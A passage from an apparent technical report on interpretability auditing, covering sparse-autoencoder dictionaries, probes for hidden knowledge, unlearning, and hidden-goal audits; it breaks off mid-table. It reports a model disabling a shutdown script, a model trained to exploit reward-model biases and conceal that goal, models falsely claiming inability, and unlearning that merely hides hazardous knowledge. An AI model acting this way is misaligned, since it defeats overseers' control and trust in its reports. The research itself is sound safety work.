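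### Training the dictionary again

If a dictionary lists the model's own concepts, a second dictionary trained in the same way should list most of them too. Paulo and Belrose tested this in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025). They kept the model and the text the same and changed only the random starting values. For a feed-forward layer of Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries of about 131,000 features each shared only about 30% of their features.

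Paulo and Belrose found such differences in three models and several dictionary designs. The older design, which penalises the sum of the strengths, was more stable than the one that keeps only a fixed number of the largest strengths. The Qwen team's public dictionaries use the less stable design.

Ecologists have a formula for this situation. To estimate the number of fish in a lake, they catch and mark some, release them, and see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Applied to the two dictionaries, it gives

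N = n₁ × n₂ / m = 131,000 × 131,000 / 39,300 ≈ 437,000

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two dictionaries and m is the number of shared features. This shouldn't be taken as a count of the model's concepts. The formula assumes that every feature is equally likely to turn up, but common ones appear in nearly every run, which makes the estimate too low. Two runs can also cut the same concept up differently, which makes it too high. It does suggest, however, that one dictionary is closer to a sample than to a census.

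Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to break up activations, but that researchers shouldn't treat it as a complete list of what the model uses. A feature that appears in only one run may still describe a real pattern that the other dictionary divided differently, so it makes sense for an auditor looking for leads to pool several dictionaries. Before reporting that a model has a specific internal concept, though, the auditor should check that it turns up in another run, or that a vector trained on labelled examples points in nearly the same direction.

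The features in a dictionary depend on its size as well as its starting point. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) examines whether there is a dictionary size at which the features are the model's basic units. The researchers moved features from a larger dictionary into a smaller one. Some improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionary had been missing something, while others could only replace features already there.

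Leask and colleagues then trained a second sparse autoencoder on the directions in the first one's dictionary. The second one split a feature for Einstein into features for scientists, Germany and famous people. Small dictionaries therefore miss some features, while large ones contain features that can be divided further, and no size avoids both problems.

However, an auditor seldom needs basic units. To check whether a model recognises Einstein, one entry for Einstein is more useful than three that also apply to Max Planck. The result matters more when an auditor counts entries. If one dictionary has 40 entries for explosives and another has 400, the difference may come entirely from the dictionaries' sizes, so the number of entries on a subject is a poor measure of how much a model knows about it.

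### Features that stay silent

The previous section's tests of feature names mostly started from passages that activate a feature. To find out what a feature misses, an auditor has to start from the concept and collect passages that contain it.

An auditor can miss part of a concept because larger dictionaries split broad features into narrower ones. For example, an auditor who finds a feature for surgery and takes it for medicine in general will miss nursing and dosages. Once the auditor knows about the split, they can easily fix this by monitoring all the narrower features together.

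Absorption is harder to notice because the broad feature survives with a gap in it. It follows from the sparsity penalty. Take the medicine direction from before, (0.6, 0, 0.8), and suppose that texts about dosages contain medicine at strength 3 plus some detail about quantities, (0, 1, 0). The activation is

3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) + (0, 1, 0) = (1.8, 1, 2.4)

A dictionary with one feature for medicine and one for quantities can rebuild this exactly with both features active. At 0.05 per active feature, the total penalty is 0.10. A single dosage feature that points along (1.8, 1, 2.4) also rebuilds it exactly, with a penalty of only 0.05. Training therefore favours a dosage feature that has absorbed the medical part, and it switches the medicine feature off on texts about dosage. The medicine feature still works on texts about surgery and nursing, so its strongest examples don't reveal the failure.

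*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated this with spelling, where the right answer is known for every word. A feature for words beginning with S was active on most such words but not on "short", which had its own feature that supplied the missing information about the first letter. Changing the size or sparsity of the dictionary didn't solve the problem.

A feature can miss an entire subtopic even when its overall figures look good. Suppose an auditor has 1,000 medical passages, 150 of them about dosages, and the medicine feature is active on 830. That is 83%, which might be acceptable for a first screen. But the feature could be active on 830 of the 850 other passages, or 98%, and on none of the 150 about dosages. A monitor for dangerous drug advice that relied on this feature would then miss the dosage conversations it was built to catch. The auditor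 should therefore report the share caught for each subtopic.

One remedy is to change how the dictionary is trained. Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) proposed Matryoshka sparse autoencoders, named after Russian nesting dolls. The first few thousand features must rebuild the activation by themselves, then a larger group that includes them must do the same, and so on. If medicine is in the smallest group and dosages are not, switching medicine off on a dosage text leaves that group with a squared error of 10. Keeping it on at strength 3 reduces the error to 1. The saving of 0.05 from switching it off no longer makes up for the larger error, so the medicine feature stays on. Google DeepMind used this technique for Gemma Scope 2. It reduces absorption but doesn't rule it out between features in the same group.

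A concept vector trained on labelled examples can avoid the gap more directly, provided that the examples of medicine include dosages.

### Whether the model uses the entry

A feature can pass all these checks and still have no effect on what the model does. To find out, the auditor runs a causal test: predict how the output will change, alter the representation, and compare the result with the prediction. Besides adding a vector, the auditor can remove one:

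h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here v is a concept vector of length one, and h · v is the projection of the activation onto it. With the medicine vector and the nurse's activation from the first section, (2, 1, 3), the projection is 3.6. Subtracting 3.6 times the vector leaves (−0.16, 1, 0.12), which has no component in the medical direction. If the model used that direction to choose between "ward" and "garage" as the next word, the choice should be less certain, while the model's grammar should hardly change. Repeating the test with a random vector of the same length shows how much damage comes from removing any direction.

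The size of the effect matters as well as its existence. An auditor might find that removing a deception vector lowers the rate of false answers from 40% to 35%, and that removing a random vector lowers it to 39%. The model appears to use the deception vector, but most of the false answers have another cause.

When removing a concept doesn't change a model's behavior, the result is harder to interpret than when it does. Other parts of the network may compensate for the change, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) cite in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* as a reason such experiments don't give clean information. The concept may also survive in another form. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) found that removing a concept's direction can leave information that a linear probe can't detect but a nonlinear one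 can. Suppose one number in the remaining activation is 1 or −1 when the concept is absent, and 3 or −3 when it is present. The average is zero either way, so no single threshold separates the two cases well. Squaring the number gives 1 when the concept is absent and 9 when it is present, and later layers can do something equivalent.

#### Separating two classes and moving between them

Beaglehole and colleagues argue that a direction that separates two classes need not be the one that moves the model between them. A small example shows why. Suppose a concept always adds 1 to the first number of an activation, while unrelated variation affects both numbers equally:

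| Text | Without the concept | With the concept |
|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| B | (5, 5) | (6, 5) |
| C | (−1, −1) | (0, −1) |

The first number alone is a poor detector of the concept, because text B scores 5 without it and text C scores 0 with it. The direction (1, −1) subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels the unrelated variation. Every text without the concept then scores 0, and every text with it scores 1.

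Steering along (1, −1) is a mistake, however, because it raises the first number, as the concept does, but also lowers the second, which the concept doesn't affect. If the second number represents formality, the steered model becomes more casual, and an auditor might conclude that the concept involves informality. The difference of means, (1, 0), detects the concept badly, but it is exactly the change the concept makes.

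The results of Beaglehole and colleagues fit this account. On HaluEval, a collection of correct and hallucinated answers, logistic regression at the best single layer detected hallucinations with 92.8% accuracy, while the Recursive Feature Machine reached 91.6%. But the Recursive Feature Machine was better at steering from Python to JavaScript. The detection and steering results involve different concepts, so they illustrate the argument without proving it. An auditor can still choose one vector for detection and another for causal tests, and judge each only on its own task.

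Causal tests on a whole map would take a long time, since each entry has to be steered at several strengths on many prompts. In a preliminary finding in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model's behaviour. If this holds up, an auditor could calculate the connections for every feature and run the slower experiments only on the promising ones. Features with weak connections would still need spot checks, because the prediction may miss some that do affect behaviour.

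### The part of the activation that no feature explains

The checks so far concern entries that exist. The most direct sign that some are missing is the reconstruction error of a sparse autoencoder, usually reported as the share of variation that it fails to explain:

unexplained share = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, and x̄ is the average activation. Suppose a typical activation differs from the average by a squared distance of 100, and the dictionary leaves 10 of this unexplained. A concept at strength 1, perpendicular to the others, contributes only 1 to the total, so the dictionary could miss ten such concepts entirely and still leave only 10 unexplained.

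A small reconstruction error can also greatly reduce the model's performance. In 2024, OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions, it performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. Most of the training compute had therefore gone into learning what the dictionary left out, though this may be only a minority of the model's concepts.

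The error is also partly systematic. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that a linear formula could predict about half of it from the original activation, although we can't tell from the formula what the map is missing.

An auditor can at least test whether the missing part matters for a particular behaviour. If a model praises its developer in suspicious circumstances, the auditor can run it again with the reconstructions in place of the activations. If the praise continues, the features are enough to produce it, and the auditor can keep searching among them. If the praise stops, and returns when the auditor adds the error back, the dictionary is missing something essential. Running this test first could save weeks of reading features that can't explain the behaviour.

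### Concepts that form curves

The map may be missing some concepts because they don't have the shape the method is designed to find. A map of directions suits concepts that are present to a greater or lesser degree. Other concepts, such as dates, ages, positions in a text or colours, have ordered values, which a model may arrange along a curve or across a surface. Researchers call these shapes concept manifolds, and Bhalla and colleagues (2026) studied the difficulties they pose for sparse autoencoders.

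The days of the week, which some models arrange in a circle, are one such case. Suppose a model does the same with months, placing them in order, 30 degrees apart, on a circle of radius 1. January is at (1, 0), April at (0, 1), July at (−1, 0) and October at (0, −1).

A dictionary might describe this circle with four directions, one for each of those months, and represent May as a mixture of April and July. Or it might learn twelve features, one per month. Twelve features give an auditor clear names but don't show that December is next to January. If there are only four, the feature named "April" is also active on March and May, so it looks imprecise even though it describes the circle well. A mixture of the two arrangements would be even harder to read.

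Steering can fail too. If an auditor moves the activation for a text about January in a straight line towards July, it passes through (0, 0), which doesn't represent any month. The model's output there may be confused, and the auditor could wrongly conclude that the model has no usable representation of months. To get from January to July, the activation has to move round the circle.

Real models count in a similar way. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (October 2025), listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, studies a counting task in which a model must track the length of a line of text. It found that geometric structure underlay the model's method. A list of features for different lengths would be correct but incomplete, because it would leave out the curve the model used.

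An auditor can look for such shapes by giving the model a full set of ordered values, averaging the activations for each one, and plotting the averages along their main directions of variation. If neighbouring values form a smooth curve, the map should record them as one concept with many values. This works only for concepts whose order the auditor already knows. For example, a model might arrange requests along a surface by risk and the user's apparent skill, and an auditor unaware of that arrangement would not know which values to plot.

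### Estimating coverage

An auditor can test a map's coverage without a full list of the model's concepts by checking a short list of concepts the model certainly has. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic did this for Claude 3 Sonnet in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). The model could name all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in their dictionary of 34 million features.

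London has 32 boroughs and the City of London, which makes 33 areas. If 20 of them had a feature, coverage would be 20/33, or 61%. With so few items, the true share could be quite different, and the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.606, n is 33 and z is 1.96. The interval is 0.595 ± 0.158, or about 44% to 75%. Reporting "61% coverage" without the interval would suggest far more precision than 33 items allow.

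Even if the researchers had found all 33 items, they could say with 95% confidence only that coverage was at least 91%. To claim at least 99% coverage at the same confidence, they would need to test 299 items and find them all.

The interval is also valid only if the items are a random sample of the concepts that matter, and London boroughs are not. Templeton and colleagues found that concepts that appeared more often in the text were more likely to have a feature. Rare precursor chemicals appear much less often in English writing than London boroughs, which are fairly common, so coverage of those chemicals could be far below 44%.

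An auditor concerned with chemicals should therefore test a random sample of them, grouped by how often they appear in the text. Suppose the map has entries for 95 of 100 common chemicals and 12 of 100 rare ones. The overall figure of 53.5% would describe neither group, while the separate figures show that searching for a common chemical is informative but failing to find a rare one means almost nothing.

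A model may represent a concept that has no entry in the dictionary. For example, it may represent Haringey through a combination of features for London, the north of the city and local government. It is worth training a probe on texts about an item before counting it as missing from the model. If the probe succeeds on new texts, the model has information about the item even though the dictionary has no entry for it.

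### The dispute over seeking a complete map

Google DeepMind and Anthropic both invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, but have since stopped treating complete understanding of a network as their main aim. Nanda and colleagues announced on 1 December 2025 that the Google DeepMind team had moved from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely to working on specific safety problems, using test tasks to check whether a method helps.

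Nanda and colleagues' reasons come partly from their own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. They compared these dictionaries by how well they rebuilt activations with few active features. They now consider that a mistake, because although a perfect reconstruction would have been valuable, nobody could say what an auditor gained when the error fell from one imperfect level to another. They also see no sign that the error will go away.

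The team learned more from testing dictionaries on practical tasks. Features were good at revealing things nobody had thought to look for, such as whether a model recognises an entity it knows facts about, but were less useful when researchers already knew what they wanted to find. Classifiers built from features didn't generally perform better on unfamiliar texts, contrary to the team's prediction. In Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, features didn't outperform a steering vector made from a single pair of prompts.

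Nanda and colleagues recommend starting with the simplest method, even if it ignores the model's internals. In one of their investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after being warned that it would be shut down before it finished a series of maths problems. The researchers investigated this without a map of the model's internal concepts. They read its written reasoning, which suggested that it was treating finishing the problems and allowing the shutdown as competing goals. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute precedence, the model always complied.

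Anthropic's interpretability team changed its priorities a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on 3 December, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team had mainly aimed to understand models fully by breaking them into interpretable components. It now concentrates on work likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on research that describes a model's thinking at other levels of abstraction.

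Lindsey puts much of the emphasis on current needs. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic must also explain real incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on outside systems, and the explanations often depend on what a model was representing when it acted.

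This weakens one part of Google DeepMind's case. Reading the written reasoning was enough in the shutdown investigation because Gemini's confusion was visible there. As models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, that method will fail more often and auditors will need to examine the models' internals. They won't necessarily need a complete map, though, because a few well-tested entries may be enough to explain a particular incident.

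Some critics think the new approach is too short-sighted. In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo objected that important discoveries often come from open-ended curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their theories would be good for. Another participant replied that the vast majority of progress comes in small steps. Newton and Darwin are also both successes, so we can learn little from them about how often undirected research fails.

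Nanda and colleagues concede much of the objection. They accept that undirected research may produce the largest breakthroughs, say their own team is divided on this, and want part of the field to pursue such research. Their claim is about where an additional researcher would be most useful. They think too many researchers already choose intellectually satisfying problems, and they advise checking after about two weeks whether an exploration is leading anywhere.

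*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises a different objection. Studying a model's internals takes extra effort, yet under the new approach it competes with methods that need no access to them. Researchers then keep the methods that win, whether or not those methods add to anyone's understanding. This is a real danger if researchers abandon a method because reading the model's written reasoning works better today, then need that method when the reasoning becomes uninformative. But an auditor with a release date can't choose a method for what it may become, so the objection applies more to what laboratories fund than to what auditors should use now.

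The most optimistic case for continuing comes from Cammarata's work on readable neurons. Cammarata retrained an improved version of an early image model at sizes that differ by a factor of 300 and found it broadly readable at every size. If the same is true of language models, the disappointing record of sparse autoencoders counts against that tool, but mapping a model's concepts may still be possible. So far, the image model is the only substantial network that Cammarata claims to mostly understand.

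How much an incomplete map limits an auditor depends on the finding. One reliable entry and a successful causal test can be enough to report that a model recognised it was being tested. To report that a model has no hidden goal, the auditor needs either high coverage or another measure of how often the search would find one. Nanda and colleagues favour experiments in which one team trains a hidden goal into a model and another tries to find it, which can measure the success rate without a list of the model's concepts. If auditors found 18 of 20 such goals, the rate would be 90%, with a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%. That rate would apply to a new model only to the extent that its goals resembled the planted ones.

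## Finding out what a model knows

To find out what a model knows, an auditor chooses a set of facts, asks the model about them, looks for evidence of them in its activations, and compares the results. Suppose a company fears that its confidential product plans ended up in a model's training data. The auditor takes 500 facts from the plans, such as which factory will make a certain pump. Each question needs a single answer that is hard to guess, because a model can get about half of yes-or-no questions right by guessing.

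The way the auditor asks affects the result. *Beyond Questions* (2026) cites evidence that models can express different knowledge in artificial tests than in natural requests, and notes that researchers haven't agreed on what it means for a language model to know a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) sets a demanding standard. The model must answer correctly however the question is phrased and in both directions, naming the factory for the pump and the pump for the factory.

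The same study checks separately whether a model has stored a fact, by prompting it to reproduce the fact in its original context on Wikipedia. If a model can do this but fails the questions, it has stored the fact but can't recall it when asked. The study identifies recall as the limiting factor. The check also works on closed models because it needs only prompts and outputs. For the product plans, the auditor would supply a page of the plan up to the point where it names the factory.

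With an open model, the auditor can look inside as well. They list 19 plausible wrong answers beside each true one, run the model on the question followed by each candidate, and have a probe score the 20 activations. The fact counts as found if the true answer scores highest, which would happen by luck 5% of the time. The results might be:

| | Found in the activations | Not found |
|---|---|---|
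| Answered correctly | 180 | 40 |
| Not answered correctly | 90 | 190 |

The auditor can report that the model knows the 180 facts that it answered and the probe found. The model almost certainly also knows the 40 that it answered but the probe didn't find, because such answers are hard to guess. The probe therefore missed 18% of the 220 facts the model is known to have.

The 90 facts that the probe found but the model didn't give are candidates for hidden knowledge. If the activations contained no information about any of the 280 unanswered facts, the probe would find only about 14 of them by chance. The auditor can therefore report that the activations contain information about many of the 90, but not why the model didn't give them. The model may have refused or failed to recall them, or training may have suppressed them.

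The conclusion is weakest for the 190 facts with neither an answer nor internal evidence. If the probe misses 18% of known facts here too, the model knows roughly 99 of the 280 unanswered facts, including roughly 18 of these 190. The true number may be higher, because facts that a model can't state may also be harder for a probe to find.

### Knowing of a thing and knowing facts about it

A model can have an entry for the pump without knowing which factory makes it. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied an intermediate signal, which indicates whether a model can recall anything about an entity. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they discarded the cases in between.

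They then searched public sparse autoencoder dictionaries for features that separated the two groups, and scored each feature like this:

separation = (share of known entities that activate it) − (share of unknown entities that activate it)

A feature that is active on 90% of known entities and 5% of unknown ones scores 0.85. The best features worked for all four types of entity and came from the middle layers. One was active on "Michael Jordan", *12 Angry Men* and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan", "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine". The researchers also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The features for unknown entities were active more often, as expected.

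The features also affected behaviour. When the researchers steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with the unknown-entity feature, it refused almost every question, and they could even make it refuse one about a famous player. With the known-entity feature, it invented details about a player who doesn't exist. The researchers used random features as a comparison. The unknown-entity feature seems to work by reducing later layers' attention to the entity's name, through which they normally retrieve facts about it. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. The steering was also strong, at about twice the length of the activation.

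An auditor could use such a feature to screen thousands of product names quickly. If the known-entity feature is active on the name of an unreleased pump, the model has probably seen the name before. But the signal would be the same whether the model knows the pump's weight and colour or its factory and launch date, so the auditor still has to test each fact.

Later work also found limits to how well the signal tracks truth. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) examined false answers that come from strong associations, such as giving a politician's birthplace as the city where they made their career. Interventions on the models' activations showed that these errors depend on much the same internal steps as correct recall. The activations mainly reflected whether the model was recalling something, and much less whether what it recalled was true.

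The neuron that Shone and Dunlap found adding "John" for both a password cracker and a Gospel also shows why an entry for a concept is not an entry for a fact. The neuron contributes a name, and the rest of the network has to connect that name to the right question. Facts are spread across many neurons. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, the researchers had to change between 44 and 273 neurons to remove each fact, for 15 of the 18 facts tested. When they removed the fact that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges as the author. It had apparently kept the idea of a famous Latin American writer but lost the link to this book.

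### Answers a model can rank but not produce

The most careful evidence that models hold more facts than they state comes from Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*. They measure knowledge of a fact by pairing every correct answer with every plausible wrong one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

This makes it possible to compare scores based on a model's outputs with scores based on its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some activation-based score gives a clearly higher average K than every output-based score.

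One of their questions was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs. Gemma 2 9B gave these results:

| Score | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|
| Probability of writing the answer | 3 of 8 |
| The same, adjusted for the answer's length | 2 of 8 |
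| Probability of replying "True" when asked whether the answer is correct | 5 of 8 |
| Linear probe on the activations | 8 of 8 |

The probe ranked the answers perfectly, but it gave "Volvo Buses" only a 46.5% chance of being correct and "Volvo" 8%. It would have rejected both if the researchers had used it to judge each answer separately with a 50% threshold. Knowledge in this sense means scoring right answers above wrong ones, which is a weaker requirement than being confident that they are right.

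Gekhman and colleagues tested about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question from Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and used a language model to judge which were correct. The probe's average K beat the best output-based score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40% but ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma, so an auditor can't apply one correction to every model.

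In 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. The researchers added the true answer to these lists, and in 9% of all questions the probe ranked this answer, which the model had never produced, above every wrong candidate. With 100 different wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the true answer first only about 1% of the time, so luck is an unlikely explanation unless the lists were very short. A more serious worry is that the added answers come from a database and the wrong ones from the model. The probe might rank real authors above invented ones regardless of who wrote the book. An auditor repeating the experiment should add real authors of other books to the candidates.

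Hidden knowledge is also hard to use. The models' ordinary answers were correct 21.2% of the time. Choosing the candidate that the probe scored highest raised this to 23.7%, or to 32.0% when the true answer was always among the candidates. This difficulty doesn't affect an auditor who already has the company's plans and wants to know whether the model has them too, because the auditor can supply the true answers.

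### Whether the probe learned the facts from its labels

A probe is trained on labelled answers, so it may learn some facts from them that the model hasn't learned. If its training data include the fact that Anna Berg is married to Tom Lind, it could learn to favour the same pair when tested on who is married to Tom Lind. The auditor would then credit the model with a fact that came from the labels.

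Gekhman and colleagues' definition rules this out by requiring that the probe not be trained on the fact it tests. They trained their probe on about 2,000 separate questions and made sure these didn't give away the test answers. They mostly used questions the model answered correctly. The model's correct answer was the positive example, and a wrong answer it gave on another attempt was the negative one. If the model hadn't known the training facts, its activations would have contained no sign of correctness, and the probe might have learned something else.

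Every positive example was the model's first choice, so the probe could learn to recognise answers the model prefers rather than true ones. But that can't explain the cases where the probe ranked a true answer first even though the model never gave that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Using very few labels is another safeguard, because 50 labeled questions can't supply the answers to a large set of unrelated ones. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) used 50 questions to find the average difference between the activations for correct and incorrect answers, then used that direction to choose answers to new questions. On a science test, comparing the probabilities Gemma 2 2B assigned to the answers gave 44.4% accuracy, while using the direction gave 66.5%. A direction found by comparing correct answers with no answer gave 27.6%, because it mostly detected the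 presence of an answer.

A probe trained on few examples can still learn the style of a test, however. Armstrong and colleagues report their largest gains, of 38 to 52 percentage points, on questions about common misconceptions, but the direction learned from science questions didn't work there. They infer that models represent several kinds of correctness separately. The direction for misconceptions might also reflect how the test's wrong answers tend to be written. The probe was far from reliable at judging single answers, ranking a correct one above an incorrect one 69.3% of the time, compared with 57.8% for the model's own probabilities.

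The auditor of the product plans can control for labels, style and popularity together by running the whole procedure on plans that the company wrote after the model's training ended. The model can't have learned the facts in these plans, so the probe should rank the true answer first about 5% of the time. If the probe does so 30% of the time, it is finding the true answers some other way, perhaps because the company gives most of its work to one factory.

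### Withheld topics and planted secrets

Models also leave out things they could easily say. Anthropic reports in its *Alignment Science Blog* that when Claude models are given a harmful version of a task they can otherwise do, they sometimes claim they can't do it instead of refusing. An auditor who took the claim literally would wrongly conclude that the model lacks the ability.

Censored models, such as the DeepSeek models that Rager and colleagues studied, are well suited to studying this because outsiders know what the models leave out. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) tests whether features can help an auditor learn what a model knows about sensitive Chinese topics. The researchers trained sparse autoencoders with about 65,000 features on a middle layer, using 90% web text and 10% chats. They then recorded which features were active at the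 start of the model's answer.

The researchers removed passages with keywords for sensitive topics from the text they used to write the feature descriptions. Otherwise, the explainer might have read passages about the Tiananmen protests and named a feature after them, and the auditor would have learned about the protests from the explainer.

When asked how Falun Gong practitioners outside China organise protests, the model activated a feature for distributing leaflets. When asked about symbols used to remember 4 June 1989, it activated two features related to protests. The second example is better evidence of what the model knows. The Falun Gong question already mentions protests and awareness campaigns, and leaflets would fit almost any campaign. The other question includes only a date and the fact that people remember it, so the link to protest probably came from the model. An auditor could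 check this by asking the same question about other dates.

Both examples reveal a topic but few details. They suggest that the model connects the date with protest, but not that it knows where the protests took place or how many people died. The features are best used to choose follow-up questions, which the auditor can test with true and false answers.

Researchers can also train a secret into a model, so that they know what an auditor should find. 凤凰网 describes models called Taboo, after the party game, which give hints about a secret word but never say it and deny it even when someone guesses correctly. With 50 such models, each with a different word, researchers could calculate how often a method finds the secret. A secret added in a short period of training may be easier to find than one learned gradually from ordinary text, so the rate might overstate how well the method works on other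 models.

### Knowledge that training was meant to remove

Developers sometimes try to remove dangerous material from a trained model through further training, which researchers call unlearning. Unlearning is hard to audit because it may change the model's answers while leaving the material in the model.

Researchers often test unlearning with WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions on hazardous subjects. A model that has forgotten the material should score about 25%, the rate for guessing among four options, but so would a model that could no longer answer anything. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) warns that a low score isn't enough evidence of selective forgetting, because aggressive unlearning methods also damage general knowledge.

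A high score can mislead too. Unlearning methods train the model to forget a set of documents, and *SHRED* (2026) found that many of the questions depend on knowledge from outside those documents. Only 46.1% of the correct answers about cybersecurity shared even one longer keyword with the documents, and many of those matches were coincidences. A model could forget everything in the documents and still answer many of the questions.

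In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap reported that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. They took public models that had been through unlearning for cybersecurity and scored them on 1,987 questions in two ways. In the usual test, the model picks a letter from A to D. In the other, the answers have no letters, and the researchers compare the probabilities the model gives to the full text of each answer.

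Some models scored close to 25% when they had to pick a letter. According to 凤凰网, however, 14 of the 23 models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning. The problem with the documents doesn't explain this difference, because if the methods had only failed to remove knowledge from other sources, the models would still have picked the right letters.

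Both tests use the model's output, so this comparison didn't require a map of its internals. The neurons helped explain how the models hid the knowledge. Some methods had created something like a backdoor, a behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. The trigger was text about cybersecurity, and it disrupted the model's internal computation. The methods that looked most successful on the usual test worked this way. With other methods, the model seemed to arrive at the answer partway through its layers and suppress it close to the output. In those models, neurons that had been active on all kinds of text became 3 to 50 times as active, or hundreds of times as active with one method.

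*Erase or Hide?* (2025) had found a similar pattern by measuring how much neurons push a model towards or away from an answer. After unlearning, the push towards the answer remained and the push away from it grew. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, the push towards the answer should have weakened.

Microsoft researchers reached a compatible result from outside the model. In *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) describe a controlled study in which a model seemed to have forgotten information under standard tests, but not under different questions and prompts. eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) gives a recovery rate of up to 84.3%, though typical rates may be much lower.

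Hiding knowledge is still safer than letting a model give it to anyone who asks, and may be most of what the developer of a closed model needs. The difference between hiding knowledge and removing it matters more for an open model, because users can change its parameters. In either case, the auditor should report only that the model no longer gives the answers, unless further evidence shows that the knowledge is gone.

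### When a search finds nothing

Nine of the 23 models didn't rank the correct answer first on most of the questions they used to get right. They may have forgotten the material or hidden it in a way this comparison can't detect. Gekhman and colleagues point out that one successful internal score is enough to demonstrate hidden knowledge, but that the number of possible scores is vast. A failed probe therefore doesn't rule out knowledge that a different probe could detect.

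Finding no entry for a fact in a concept map is even weaker evidence that the model doesn't know it. The map may leave out many of the model's concepts, and a fact spread over 200 neurons may have no entry of its own even in a map that includes every concept involved.

How much a failed search should reassure an auditor depends on how often it misses things:

P(knows, given nothing found) = mp / (mp + (1 − f)(1 − p))

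Here p is the probability, before the search, that the model knows the fact, m is the share of known facts that the search misses, and f is how often the search seems to find a fact that the model doesn't know. Suppose p is 50%. With the probe from the product plans, m is 0.18 and f is 0.05, so finding nothing lowers the probability to 16%. With a search that misses 70% of known facts, it falls only to 42%.

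A second search helps if it fails for different reasons than the first. If it had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent of the first's, it would lower the 16% to about 3%. Two linear probes trained on the same labels will tend to miss the same facts, so the second would add little. Combining a probe with a test of whether the model can complete the original passage would be better.

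Models that really lack the knowledge would give auditors a baseline. Anthropic has experimented with removing harmful information about weapons from training data, and with confining sensitive knowledge to modules that developers can switch off. If an unlearned model gave the same results as one trained on filtered data on every test, that would be much better evidence of forgetting than a score of 25%.

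A model may be able to work out a fact it has never learned. For example, it could work out a charity's total number of staff by adding up the figures for each department. Gekhman and colleagues leave such related facts out of their definition of knowledge. To find out whether a model could help with something dangerous, an auditor therefore has to test both whether it can do the task and whether it has stored each fact.

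## Looking for hidden goals and unspoken beliefs before release

An auditor looking for a hidden goal doesn't know what the goal is or whether there is one. They therefore have nothing to compare the model's activations with, whereas an auditor checking for leaked product plans can use the plans themselves. Researchers test how well such a search works by training a secret goal into a model and asking other people to find it.

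### The secret-goal test

For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built such a model from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers train chat models partly on scores from a reward model, a second network that imitates people's ratings of answers. The secret goal was to do whatever reward models score highly, even when that was worse for the user.

The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about a supposed Oxford study that had found 52 biases in reward models. According to these documents, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases. It also exploited the other five, along with new ones described in a prompt, so it had learned a general goal rather than 47 separate habits. Further training on hostile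 questions taught it to hide the goal.

Four teams who knew none of this had up to three days to investigate. They had to explain why the model ended poems with a verse about the poem itself, and to list more than 90% of the biases.

| Team | Access | How they found the goal | Hours of work | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Model and training data | A feature for reward model bias | 1.5 | 1.5 |
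| 2 | Model and training data | Features and forced openings | 11 | 31 |
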